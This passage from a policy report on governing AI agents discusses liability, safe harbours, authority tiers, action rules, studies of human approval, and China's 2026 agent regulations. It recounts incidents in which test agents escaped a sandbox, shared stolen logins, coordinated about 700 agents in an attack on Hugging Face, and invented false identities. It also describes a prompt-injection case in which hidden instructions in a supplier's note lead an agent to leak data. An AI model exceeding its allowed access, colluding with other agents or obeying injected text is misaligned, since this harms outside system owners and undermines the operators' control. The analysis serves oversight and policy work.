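Critics of open-ended liability argue that companies would learn what "reasonable safeguards" means only by being sued. In Amazon v. Perplexity, it took nine months from the filing of the suit to get an appeals court's view of a single element of the statute, and the judges ruled on a preliminary record and confined their answer to one product's design. A court deciding whether a sandbox was adequate would need expert evidence about technology that the developer might have replaced by the time it ruled. The most obvious test case will probably never reach a court, because Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has said that he does not plan to sue OpenAI.

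Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told the hearing that agents often work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail. Companies therefore use other AI systems to monitor them. A jury cannot easily decide whether such a monitor is good enough by asking what a sensible person would have done, because nobody has run one for long.

Liability might also make companies less open. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of their incidents while the legal risk seemed small. If such accounts could support a prosecution, as Ohm's word substitution implies, company lawyers would advise publishing less, and other developers would learn less about what went wrong. Painter wanted more public reporting of incidents and of how well safeguards work.

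Defenders of liability can answer some of these objections. Businesses already live with duties of reasonable care in medicine, construction and transport, and those duties became more definite as courts decided cases and professional bodies wrote standards. A company unsure of its duty can also be more cautious, which is what Hawley wants. The argument that courts will clarify the duty is stronger for frequent accidents than for rare, severe ones, which give courts fewer cases to learn from.

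### Who ends up paying

Contracts can also make a liability law ineffective. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI developers has rewritten its commercial terms so that business customers are "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Ilia Kolochenko, a data-protection lawyer, expects the operator to be fully liable even when another company's model powers its tool. He warns in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* that suing the model's supplier afterwards rarely works, because the disclaimers in such contracts tend to hold up.

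These terms bind only the companies that accept them, so a third party whose systems an agent breaks into can still sue the developer if the law allows it. But a contract can make the customer repay the developer afterwards, although the tests at OpenAI had no outside customer who could have done so. Who pays matters because the customer decides which accounts an agent can use and what to ask of it, while only the developer can change how the model behaves when a task turns out to be hard. If the customer pays for everything, the developer has less reason to fix the model, and a small customer may not have the money to compensate anyone. Competition might correct some of this, since customers could choose suppliers that accept more of the risk, but only if they can tell which agents are safer. Congress could also bar developers from transferring their duty by contract.

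The effect of the criminal provisions would depend on prosecutors' willingness to use them. A June 2026 executive order directs the Justice Department to give priority to AI-enabled intrusions under existing law, but Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, has described a narrower aim. He told Hawley at a congressional hearing in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models intending to commit a crime, and should not punish those who lawfully created something that a criminal then altered. None of the companies whose tests went wrong created a model with that intention. Patel's example also assumes that a criminal alters the model, so it does not address a lawful model that breaks into systems without being instructed to. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, has described a broader aim, saying that the department will investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks criminal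 law. Under the current statute, Patel's approach would exclude few cases that prosecutors could prove. If Congress made recklessness sufficient for liability, prosecutors who followed his approach would rarely use the new offence.

Supporters can reply that much of the bill does not depend on the FBI. State attorneys general could seek court orders, and Florida's has already sued OpenAI under existing law. Victims could claim damages without waiting for a prosecutor, if they discover the intrusion and want to sue.

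### Safe harbours

Robert Knake, a former White House cybersecurity official, has proposed a safe harbour that would protect firms from some or all liability if they can show that they took listed precautions. Ohio has had a safe harbour for data breaches since 2018. A business there that keeps a written security programme in line with a recognised industry framework can use this as a defence if it is sued for failing to protect data. Following a framework is voluntary, but a business that follows one knows in advance that it can use this defence.

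For AI agents, this would combine a standard with a rule. Everyone would still owe a general duty of reasonable care, and a company that wanted certainty could get it by following the list. The list could also include prompt reporting of incidents, which would partly address the worry about secrecy because companies would gain protection by disclosing them.

Whether this worked would depend on which precautions the list required. If it had required only a sandbox with no direct internet connection, OpenAI would have qualified in July, and Hugging Face would have lost its claim against a company whose agents had been escaping for six weeks. A requirement to stop testing after any sign of escape and find the cause before resuming would have been stricter. In the Irregular tests, an independent check that the environment was really offline would have caught the mistake. The incidents exposed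 the need for these precautions, and someone drafting the list in May would probably have missed a few.

A safe harbour also gives up some of the intended advantage of liability, because a company that has met every item on the list has little reason to spend money on a better, unlisted precaution, even if its own engineers know of one. Legislators can reduce this problem by treating compliance as evidence of care but not proof, or by withholding protection from a company that knew the listed measures were failing. Either change brings back some of the uncertainty that the list was supposed to remove.

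Who writes the list may depend on politics. At the September hearing Hawley rejected letting AI companies write their own regulations, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has told lawmakers that he opposes exempting AI labs from liability. A safe harbour with demanding conditions is different from an exemption, but the companies that know most about useful precautions would also gain most from a list that is easy to satisfy. Whoever writes the list would also have to decide which agents it covers, since precautions that make sense for an agent trained to find software flaws would be excessive for one that books restaurant tables.

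## The case for limits that depend on an agent's authority

In an article for Common Dreams on 9 September 2026, Gleb Tsipursky, a behavioural scientist who advises organisations on adopting AI, urged Congress to tie safeguards to an agent's authority. By authority he means what the agent's operator allows it to do, such as holding credentials, running code, reaching a network and spending money. The law could instead base safeguards on the capability of the underlying model, using test scores or a threshold such as human-level performance.

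### Tsipursky's argument

Tsipursky was responding to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban AI systems that surpass humans. He thinks Congress should keep debating that question but can regulate powers in the meantime. His argument has four premises:

1. A capable model does damage in the world only when it has enough access to act.
2. Regulators can observe an agent's powers, whereas people will argue for years about how to define and measure its intelligence.
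3. An agent with more powers can do more damage.
4. Safeguards slow work down, so the strictest ones belong where the possible damage is greatest.

Tsipursky concludes that an operator's duties should rise with the powers it gives an agent. An assistant that summarises memos would face few requirements. An agent that can log in to live business systems, run code or make purchases would need an isolated environment, limited credentials, human approval for high-impact actions, strict logging, rate limits and a reliable way to shut it down. A class of agents defined by its powers is an *authority tier*. Tsipursky does not specify how many tiers there should be or how to divide them, so a statute would have to settle both.

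Much of the proposal's appeal comes from the premise that an agent's authority can be observed. "A system either can or cannot reach a protected database," Tsipursky writes. A company can list the accounts it has given an agent, and an inspector can check the list. In *AI Infrastructure Needs Authority Budgets Before Agents Get the Keys*, he describes an agent that helps run a broadband network. It could read measurements and recommend changes but would need explicit approval to alter routing, reset credentials, change billing records or spend money. In *A Democracy That Uses AI Agents Needs Permission Receipts*, he asks institutions to write such limits on a single page that a manager can read without technical help. The page would list what the agent can read and change, whom it can contact, how much it can spend, when its credentials expire and which actions need a named person's approval.

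Some companies already work roughly like this. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, found that several safety-critical organisations let AI only complete code inside components that people have designed. Another organisation let agents help write requirements, code and tests. Authority also varied within a single organisation, where agents might write and review most of the code while people decided its overall architecture. China's official version of the idea divides decisions between the user and the agent.

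The Hugging Face intrusion exposes a weakness in the argument, which is that an inspector can see what powers an operator has granted but not what further powers an agent can acquire. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection and could reach little besides an internal package server, so a tier system based on granted network access would have ranked them low. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. A list of each agent's permissions would have shown almost nothing about what they could do together. Tsipursky concedes that agents which pool credentials, tools and information can have more effective authority than any one permission screen shows.

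A regulator cannot estimate what an agent could acquire without knowing how good its model is at finding flaws, and Tsipursky's proposal was meant to avoid having to measure that. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent's technical capability as everything it can do given its model, tools, credentials and environment. Under that definition, two agents with identical accounts differ in capability if one runs on a stronger model. Tsipursky's wider plan does include tests of whether agents seek extra privileges or coordinate with one another. The most defensible version of his proposal would therefore use an agent's granted powers to set its minimum tier and let test results move it to a higher one.

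### Sorting one agent's actions

Tiers say how carefully an operator must control an agent. Somebody still has to decide what the agent may do, which is the job of *action rules*. An action rule names an action and states whether the agent may take it freely, only with approval, or never. Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its software. The agent fixes faults, updates components and prepares new versions, which customers download as packages. Its rules might look like this:

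| Action | Rule | Who approves | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the company's own code repository | Free | Nobody each time; the head of engineering grants access once | Files the agent opened, with times |
| Propose a change to the code | Free to propose; approval needed to adopt | A developer who knows that part of the code | The change, the test results and the reviewer's name |
| Publish a package | Approval needed | A named release manager | The exact files, the version, the approver and the time |
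| Use a credential found online | Prohibited | Nobody at the company | Where the agent found it, the blocked attempt and the notice to its owner |
| Probe another firm's server | Prohibited | Nobody at the company | The address, the blocked attempt and the alert to security staff |

The sorting depends on how easily people can undo an action and who bears the consequences. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse, and permissions that adapt to risk in areas such as healthcare. A developer can easily reject a bad proposal, but a bad package is harder to recall because other systems may already have run it, as happened in Anthropic's test. The two prohibited actions affect outsiders' systems, and no manager at the company can authorise that.

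"Publish a package" is still too broad a permission. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that each permission name the resource, the operation, any limits on amounts or settings, an expiry date, whether the agent may pass it on, and the approval it requires. The release manager would then approve one version of one package, for one registry, until Friday evening. If the agent handed the job to a second agent, the second should get no more authority than the first had. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials that enforce this cryptographically, so an agent that passes them on can reduce their permissions but never expand them. Such credentials would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from sharing the Hugging Face logins, because nobody had issued those logins to them.

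### The same probe with the owner's consent

Companies regularly pay specialists to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, which is called penetration testing. If the software company's agent did this work for a client, it would send the client's server the same traffic that the table prohibits, but the client's contract would make it lawful. The rule therefore has to depend on who owns the system and whether the owner has agreed, as well as on the action itself.

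A prohibition with exceptions can express this. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses a formal language, developed by Gelfond and Lobo, that distinguishes strict rules from rules that hold "normally". In that style, the last row of the table becomes:

- *d1*: normally ¬permitted(probe *S*)
- *d2*: normally permitted(probe *S*) if the owner of *S* has consented to this test
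- prefer(*d2*, *d1*)

The symbol ¬ means "not", and the last line gives the exception priority over the general rule. If nobody has recorded consent, the exception does not apply and the prohibition stands. The order matters because an agent will often not know whether anyone has consented.

It is harder to establish that the consent is real. In Anthropic's most serious incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's web address, so a rule that identified the target by name would not have stopped the agent. The contract should instead list the exact addresses, the dates and the methods the owner accepts, and software outside the agent's control should check each target against the list. If the server is rented, the hosting company may also have its own conditions for tests.

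Whether a milder action is allowed also depends on context. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that an institution can authorise a piece of text as analysis but prohibit executing it. The maintenance agent, for instance, might be allowed to write a scanning program for a security report but not to run it on a stranger's server. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of a research agent that may inspect a project's code but may not contact its maintainer. The rule "may work with open-source projects" would, on its own, leave the agent to decide whether it could contact the maintainer.

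### Permitted steps with a prohibited result

Suppose the repository contains a file of customers' passwords. The agent reads it, which the table allows, and copies it into the next package while fixing a bug. It then asks the release manager to approve the new version. The package has the right name and is going to the right registry, so the manager approves it, and the company publishes the passwords.

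Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how often people mistakenly approve requests that break a user's restrictions. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to put raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the approved auditor. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of approval prompt.

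| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next step | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the next step | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

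Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts, first the exact details of the step and then the original restriction and the history. Stating the combined consequence seemed to help further, but the study was too small to rule out that this was chance. Even with the best prompt, reviewers let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the ordinary prompt.

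Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, proved that for some rules, checking one action or even one whole run at a time can never be enough. Their example is a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free but may not let the reasons for busy periods affect what it offers. It might avoid offering the hour after a confidential job interview, while happily offering the hour after an ordinary meeting. Each message looks innocent. The rule can be written as a condition on any two runs, *t* and *t′*:

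if *A*(*t*) = *A*(*t′*), then *O*(*t*) = *O*(*t′*)

Here *A* is the request together with the information the assistant may rely on, and *O* is what it discloses. The assistant breaches the rule if two runs have the same *A* but different *O*. No single run can break the rule on its own, so a monitor that sees one run at a time can detect breaches only if it also raises some false alarms. The operator must either compare runs or accept false alarms, for instance by blocking every message after the assistant has read a private reason. Agents also behave somewhat randomly, so even comparing runs gives only statistical evidence.

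The proof applies to rules about what may *influence* an agent, which are a small part of any table. The published passwords are an easier case because a monitor that records where each file came from could catch them within a single run. Pandey and colleagues ran a live agent 60 times, and in 22 of those runs it broke a consent rule through a combination of permitted steps. A guard that tracked the combination stopped the failures, while one that checked only whether each action fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference. Action rules can therefore handle many cumulative failures if the software enforcing them keeps a history.

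### How people use the "approval needed" class

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people overuse the option of having an agent ask first. This option is an attractive compromise because it postpones the decision until someone knows the details. The analysis covered 113 people without professional software backgrounds, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

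One group of people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what the agent asked for. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. The share of excessive actions the group blocked was 20 percentage points lower than the share blocked by people who set no rules and judged each action as it came. The group also did worse than an automated reviewer.

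A release manager knows more about packages than Yan's participants knew about agents, and may lose their job over a bad approval, so companies might do better. But the result weakens the assumption, which Tsipursky shares with many companies, that any human approval step adds protection. It also suggests that the table could be improved by reserving "approval needed" for the few actions that deserve an expert's attention, letting the agent take easily reversed actions freely, and prohibiting those that no approver could properly authorise.

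### Actions that nobody listed

The company's table will be out of date as soon as somebody connects the agent to a new tool. Programmers' standard answer is to refuse whatever the rules do not expressly permit. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) builds this "default-deny" setting into its rules for agents. The setting blocks harmful actions that nobody foresaw, but it also blocks useful ones. For example, the maintenance agent might find an urgent security fix on a registry that nobody had listed and have to leave the software vulnerable until a manager was available to approve it.

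Rules about consequences stay useful longer than rules about specific tools. If a company prohibits spending money without approval, the rule also covers payment services introduced later. Software then has to identify which tools can spend money. Yan built a system that used a language model to do this and tested it on 100 unfamiliar tools, chosen to include difficult ones. Its labels matched human labels on the main action for 90% of the tools and on the complete set of actions for 69%. This method avoids relying on a list of tools that goes out of date, but a wrong label could leave a dangerous tool outside the rule meant to cover it.

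Other conduct cannot be described precisely at all. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes that websites publish machine-readable rules for visiting agents. For conduct such as sending unsolicited messages and making bulk bookings, it uses plain-language guidelines marked "must" or "should", which it acknowledges are harder to enforce. The false identities that AISI's agent invented belong in this group, because rules about which buttons an agent may click on a website would not have captured what was wrong with them.

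Default-deny also works only where software can block the agent's actions. OpenAI's test network was close to a default-deny system, but the agents got out through a flaw in its one approved route, and a table of rules can't repair such a flaw.

Tsipursky acknowledges that approvals slow work and that narrow access limits useful automation, and he would match oversight to the possible impact. Legislators could avoid some of the difficulty by leaving the table out of the statute and instead requiring operators in the higher tiers to keep one, name the approvers and preserve the records. Each company would write its own rows and update them as its tools changed. Such a statute would be easier to draft and would go out of date more slowly. But a careless company could write permissive rows, and a court would again have to decide whether the company's rules were reasonable.

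### The right to act through an agent

Limiting agents also burdens their users. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that online platforms already have almost unlimited freedom to block agents, often secretly, and that the law should restrain the platforms. They start from a *delegation principle* that someone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent.

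Pattison and colleagues reason that a delegate needs no entitlement of its own, because it exercises one the user already has. A website's owner should not normally care which browser a customer chooses, and on this view the same is true of an agent. A platform's owner might object that they can stop customers from lending their accounts to friends. Pattison and colleagues answer that a friend gets something they would otherwise have had to pay for, whereas an agent is not a potential customer and gains nothing for itself. The benefits to users could be large. Agents could compare prices, challenge unfair charges and make it easier to leave a service, giving ordinary people some of the help the wealthy get from lawyers and personal assistants.

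Two further principles limit the right. Agents would have to identify themselves and the people they act for, and platforms would have to disclose which agents they block and why. On sites that people can visit anonymously, an agent could show that it had a user's authority without naming the user. Restrictions would have to be proportionate, meaning that they serve a legitimate aim that no milder measure would achieve and that their costs do not outweigh their benefits. Fraud, heavy server load and the privacy of other people could justify a restriction, but protecting a platform from competition could not.

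This principle and the table give the same result for the two prohibited actions. A user has no right to log in with a stranger's password or probe another firm's server, and so cannot delegate that right to an agent. The results differ when an online shop objects to its customers' agents, as in Amazon v. Perplexity. If every action needed the consent of the system's owner, the shop could exclude an agent for any reason or none. Under the delegation principle, it would need a good reason, because the customer already has access. An action rule that reflected this would let owners refuse strangers freely but require them to justify refusing an agent that does only what its user could do.

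Platforms have serious objections. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question can generate 20 times the traffic of a human visitor. Companies that harvest web pages to train AI could also pose as users' agents. By one estimate, these harvesters produced up to 32 times as much traffic as users' agents at the harvesters' peak in 2025. Pattison and colleagues reply that platforms could charge for heavy use, limit it, and block anything that failed to identify itself. Volunteer communities have a different problem. Wikipedia's volunteer reviewers banned an agent called TomWikiAssist after it began writing articles in March 2026, and Pattison and colleagues accept the ban. Hundreds of such agents could exhaust the reviewers, even if each one identified itself honestly.

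American property and competition law also does not generally require companies to help their rivals. Pattison and colleagues concede this and want Congress to change the law. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed such a change in the AI AGENT Act. A discussion draft appeared in June, and he introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role at Hugging Face. The worry behind the bill, according to Tech Policy Press, is that platforms that have used recommendation algorithms to control what people see could use their own agents to control what people do.

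The draft AI AGENT Act would let people appoint an agent to shop, bank, book travel or manage their social media accounts on large platforms (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, 2026). The agent would have no more access than its user and could not pass its authority to another agent without the user's specific consent. It would have to follow the user's directions, avoid foreseeable harm and keep real-time records, and its provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Platforms could set security standards and turn away agents that failed them, but they would have to report any refusal publicly, and the provider could appeal to the FTC.

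The bill therefore combines a right to use agents with many of the controls that Tsipursky recommends. It is weaker on what happens when an agent exceeds its instructions. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the bill does not divide losses between consumers, sellers, platforms and providers. A user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" might get a far more expensive room than expected, and the bill does not settle who should pay. The firm also asks how much compulsory access would expose platforms to new attacks. Pattison and colleagues likewise assume that an agent stays within the scope its user has set, an assumption that the 2026 incidents put in doubt. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee but had not become law by early December 2026. It faces the same January deadline as Hawley and Murphy's bill.

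### Agents that defend networks

Human approval is least practical when an agent is defending against an attack. In an electricity grid, a defensive system may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop a failure from spreading. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) argue that in such cases people should decide in advance, by setting an "autonomy envelope" within which the agent can act alone.

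In the grid example, the agent could cut off part of the computer network, reroute control traffic or slow suspicious connections. It could not touch the relays and safety controls that protect physical equipment. Each automatic measure would expire after a set time unless a person renewed it, and the agent would switch to a safe fallback if its sensors failed. Yazdinejad and colleagues also give a rule for when it must involve a person:

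if *t* > *T*, or confidence < *τ*<sub>C</sub>, or risk > *τ*<sub>R</sub>, or externality > *τ*<sub>X</sub>, then escalate and restrict actions

The agent must escalate when it has acted alone for longer than the limit *T*, when it is not confident enough that an attack is under way, when its response could do too much damage, or when the effects on outsiders exceed a threshold. Operators and regulators would choose the four limits. Crossing any one of them triggers escalation, so an agent that is certain of an attack must still stop and ask before disrupting a neighbouring company's network.

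The proposal is a design with a stylised example, and nobody has yet shown that regulators could set the thresholds well. Actions are also hard to specify in advance. The proposal lists deception, such as luring an intruder to a decoy system, both among the actions that the agent may take automatically and among those that require a person, so a real operator would have to decide which decoys were harmless. Even a permitted action can have effects abroad. Isolating a substation in one country may disturb the supply in another, whose government could mistake the disturbance for an attack.

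Some people would let defenders go further and "hack back", entering an attacker's systems to stop the attack or recover stolen data. Their case is reasonable, because the victim sees the attack first and has the best evidence. The police may take weeks, and the intrusion at Hugging Face spread within hours. But the CFAA makes no exception for victims, so American companies that hacked back would generally be breaking the law.

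The experts at a Harvard discussion all opposed leaving retaliation to companies, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation*. Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, expected reckless firms with few lawyers to take on North Korea, rather than careful strikes by companies like Google and Microsoft. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, imagined a defensive agent that traces an intruder to London or Berlin and attacks. If the other side also used agents, the agents would react to each other as fast as trading algorithms do, leaving no time for anyone to calm things down.

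A retaliating agent could also hit the wrong target. OpenAI's agents used an unrelated service as a relay, and for days Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. Striking back at the apparent source could have damaged an innocent company. Hugging Face instead acted only within its own systems, which required nobody else's consent.

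## China's division of decisions between user and agent

On 8 May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, three Chinese agencies issued the country's first national policy on AI agents, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The agencies were the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet; the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The policy sets out which decisions the user should make and which the agent should make. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full English translation.

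Most of the 38 items promote agents rather than restrain them. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports 19 recommended uses in fields from scientific research to social governance, and the government wants agents and similar applications to reach an adoption rate above 70% by 2027. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, argues in 鉅亨網's *中國三部門聯合發表新規 推動智能體規範應用與創新發展* that clear rules should accompany this promotion because they reduce market uncertainty, steer companies towards compliant products and give the public enough confidence to use agents widely.

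The Opinions define an agent as an intelligent system "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". The definition does not depend on how powerful the underlying model is, so it covers a phone assistant as well as the agents OpenAI was testing in July.

### The three classes of decision

Item 6 of the Opinions distinguishes:

- decisions that only the user may make
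- decisions that the agent may make if the user authorises them
- decisions that the agent may make by itself

The user has the right to know what the agent does by itself and to make the final decision about it. The agent must not go beyond what the user has authorised.

These classes resemble the three settings of an action rule, but a decision reserved to the user is prohibited only for the agent, and the user can still make it.

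The user's right to a final decision also makes the classes less distinct than they seem, because the user can overrule even a decision the agent makes alone. Unlike authorisation, overruling comes after the decision, so it helps only if the user finds out in time and the result is still reversible.

Item 6 is an instruction to define the boundaries clearly, but it gives no examples of any class, sets no deadline and names no body to define them. Geopolitechs expects product features such as automatic payments, file deletion and emails to customers to increasingly become regulatory questions.

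### Booking and paying for a trip

Suppose a user in Beijing asks an agent to arrange two nights in Shanghai, with a flight for up to 1,500 yuan and a hotel for up to 600 yuan a night. Phones already come with agents for such errands. *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (2026), from the People's Daily website 人民网, gives booking flights, ordering takeaways and answering messages as examples. The Opinions leave open how to divide such decisions between user and agent, so the table shows one plausible division.

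| Step | Who decides | What the user can know or change |
|---|---|---|
| Compare flights and hotels | The agent | See the options it considered and reject its choice |
| Reserve a refundable room within the limit | The agent | Cancel before the hotel's deadline |
| Give the airline the user's identity number | The agent, once the user authorises it | Check beforehand what the airline will receive |
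| Buy a non-refundable ticket | The agent, once the user authorises it | Check the flight, passenger and price before payment |
| Take out a loan offered at the checkout | The user only | The agent may show the offer but not accept it |

Mondaq's *如何在AI智能体的部署中针对高风险动作设置审批节点*, a Chinese lawyer's guide for companies, is stricter about money. It recommends that agents prepare payments and purchases but that people approve them, with double or specialist approval before any money is sent. The guide also adds a class of forbidden actions, which item 6 lacks. It would generally forbid an agent to delete logs or raise its own permissions.

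If the only ticket left costs 1,700 yuan, the agent has to stop and ask, because buying it would exceed the user's authorisation. A 1,400-yuan ticket with a six-hour stopover is a harder case, because it is within the price limit but few people would want it for so short a trip. Wei Tao, the chief technology security officer of Ant Group, has said that agents' limits are hard to define exactly because agents work mainly from natural language, which is ambiguous.

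The word *authorisation* can also mislead, because in the Opinions it means the user's consent, not that of whoever owns the systems the agent accesses. If an agent finds a company's discount login exposed online and uses it to get a cheaper fare, the user may be pleased, but neither the airline nor the company has agreed. Item 6 requires decisions to comply with the law, which would rule this out, but it does not explain how an agent should determine whether an owner has consented.

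Under an MIIT notice of 6 November, app stores should have app developers declare, with an electronic signature, whether agents may operate their apps, according to IT之家's *工信部加强智能体终端设备进网管理，规范终端与智能体适配*. An agent may not operate an app whose developer has not agreed. The agent in the example could therefore use the airline's app only if the airline allowed it, whatever the user wanted. This is close to the opposite of the delegation principle that Pattison and colleagues propose, under which a platform would need a good reason to refuse. Going by the published summary, a Chinese shop in Amazon's position could keep agents out of its app simply by withholding its signature.

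### Prohibited conduct and sensitive sectors

The Opinions contain no list of actions that agents may never take. Item 10 comes closest. It calls for stronger security management to prevent people from using agents for automated attacks, privacy violations, false information, fraud and other crimes. Item 5 concerns agents that spread harmful values or exploit their users through data or human-like behaviour, and mentions the risk of addiction and emotional dependence among children and the elderly. Much of this conduct was already illegal, and the Opinions add no new penalties for it.

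The planned controls are more specific for sensitive sectors and key industries, where the CAC and the sector's regulator are to decide which uses of agents to allow. They can require a company to file information about its agent with the authorities, submit the agent for testing and recall it if it proves defective. The Opinions also support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. For everyday entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies' own assessments, reports to the authorities, platform rules and industry self-discipline.

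These tiers depend on where a company uses an agent and how much harm the agent could do there, whereas Tsipursky's depend on the agent's powers, so the two can give different results. An agent that only summarises notes in a hospital might face filing and testing, while an office agent with administrator access to a company's whole network might not. The wording of the Opinions would allow regulators to correct this by treating broad access as a sign of high potential impact.

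### How registration would work

Item 4 proposes that China explore registration platforms for agents. A platform would give each agent a digital identity, let people and other agents search for it, and publish a declaration of what it can do. It would also hold information about the agent's developer, deployment, interfaces and compliance certificates.

The technical groundwork appeared in June as seven national standards, GB/Z 185-2026. They cover overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, capability descriptions, how agents find each other, how they cooperate and how they use tools. *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (祝, 2026) explains that an agent would have an identity code, an account and credentials, which other systems could check before working with it. On 21 July officials held an event in Beijing to promote the standards. *China unveils first national standard system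 for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that agents in key industries received more than 2,000 identity codes there.

A travel-booking agent could use such a code to prove to a hotel's booking agent that it came from a known company. If it booked the wrong room, the hotel would know whom to contact. The system would offer much less protection against an agent that breaks in with a stranger's password, because that agent does not need to show its own code. Wang Zhiqin, vice-president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, said in July that the network of connected agents was still at an early, exploratory stage.

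### Which instruments are binding

The Chinese government uses "opinions" to tell officials and industry what it wants and which rules to prepare. The May Opinions set no penalties or effective date, but English-language coverage sometimes makes them sound stricter. A Reuters article in The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, describes them as rules that require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. The corresponding item calls for developing tools to do this and does not name anyone who would be in breach for lacking them.

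| Instrument | Date in 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation Opinions | 8 May | Policy, with no penalties |
| GB/Z 185 standards on connecting agents | June | Voluntary guidance |
| Guideline on deploying and using agents | 1 July | Voluntary guidance |
| Mandatory standard on agent security | Plan approved in July | None yet; still in drafting in September |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | 14 September | Voluntary guidance |
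| Industry self-discipline convention | 4 November | A promise by 20 organisations |
| MIIT notice on devices with agents | 6 November | Requirements tied to the licensing of devices |

The mandatory standard, Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications, could change this picture most. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026) calls it the world's first compulsory national standard for agent security. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, is leading the drafting with two government-backed technical bodies. The aim is to turn broad safety principles into requirements that a laboratory can test, which regulators could then use to decide which products may enter the market. Chinese law already forbids companies to sell products or services that fail a mandatory standard, and a draft regulation that the CAC published in July (国家互联网信息办公室, 2026) would repeat this rule for internet information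 services. The market regulator also plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory when the time is right, according to *【ＡＩ】智能體互聯國家標準發布，小米、快手等企業參與編制* (經濟通, 2026).

Framework 3.0 comes from TC260, a national technical committee on cybersecurity that works under the CAC's guidance. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is not compulsory but that regulators can measure companies against it. A company that ignores voluntary guidance may therefore still have trouble with its regulator. TC260's guideline of 1 July on deploying and using agents is also voluntary, and USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes it as supporting compliance with existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

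CAICT and 19 other organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, issued the self-discipline convention. Its eight measures include monitoring agents while they run and cutting them off when they behave abnormally. The Singaporean newspaper 联合早报 reports in *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) that the convention also promises users final control over "important matters". This promise is weaker than item 6, which gives users final control over everything an agent does by itself, and companies can argue about which matters are important. The signatories have accepted supervision by industry bodies and the public, but the published accounts mention no penalty for breaking the convention.

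The MIIT notice has more practical force because phones need a licence to connect to Chinese networks. Makers of phones, tablets and wearable devices with preinstalled agents must now have the agents checked during the licensing tests. A maker upgrading an agent on devices already in use must give MIIT a plan and then a report, and can offer the new service only after an expert assessment. App stores must either set a deadline for developers of unchecked agents to comply or remove the agents. The checks include how an agent uses its permissions and carries out tasks. The notice covers a phone assistant that books flights but not an agent that a company runs on its own servers.

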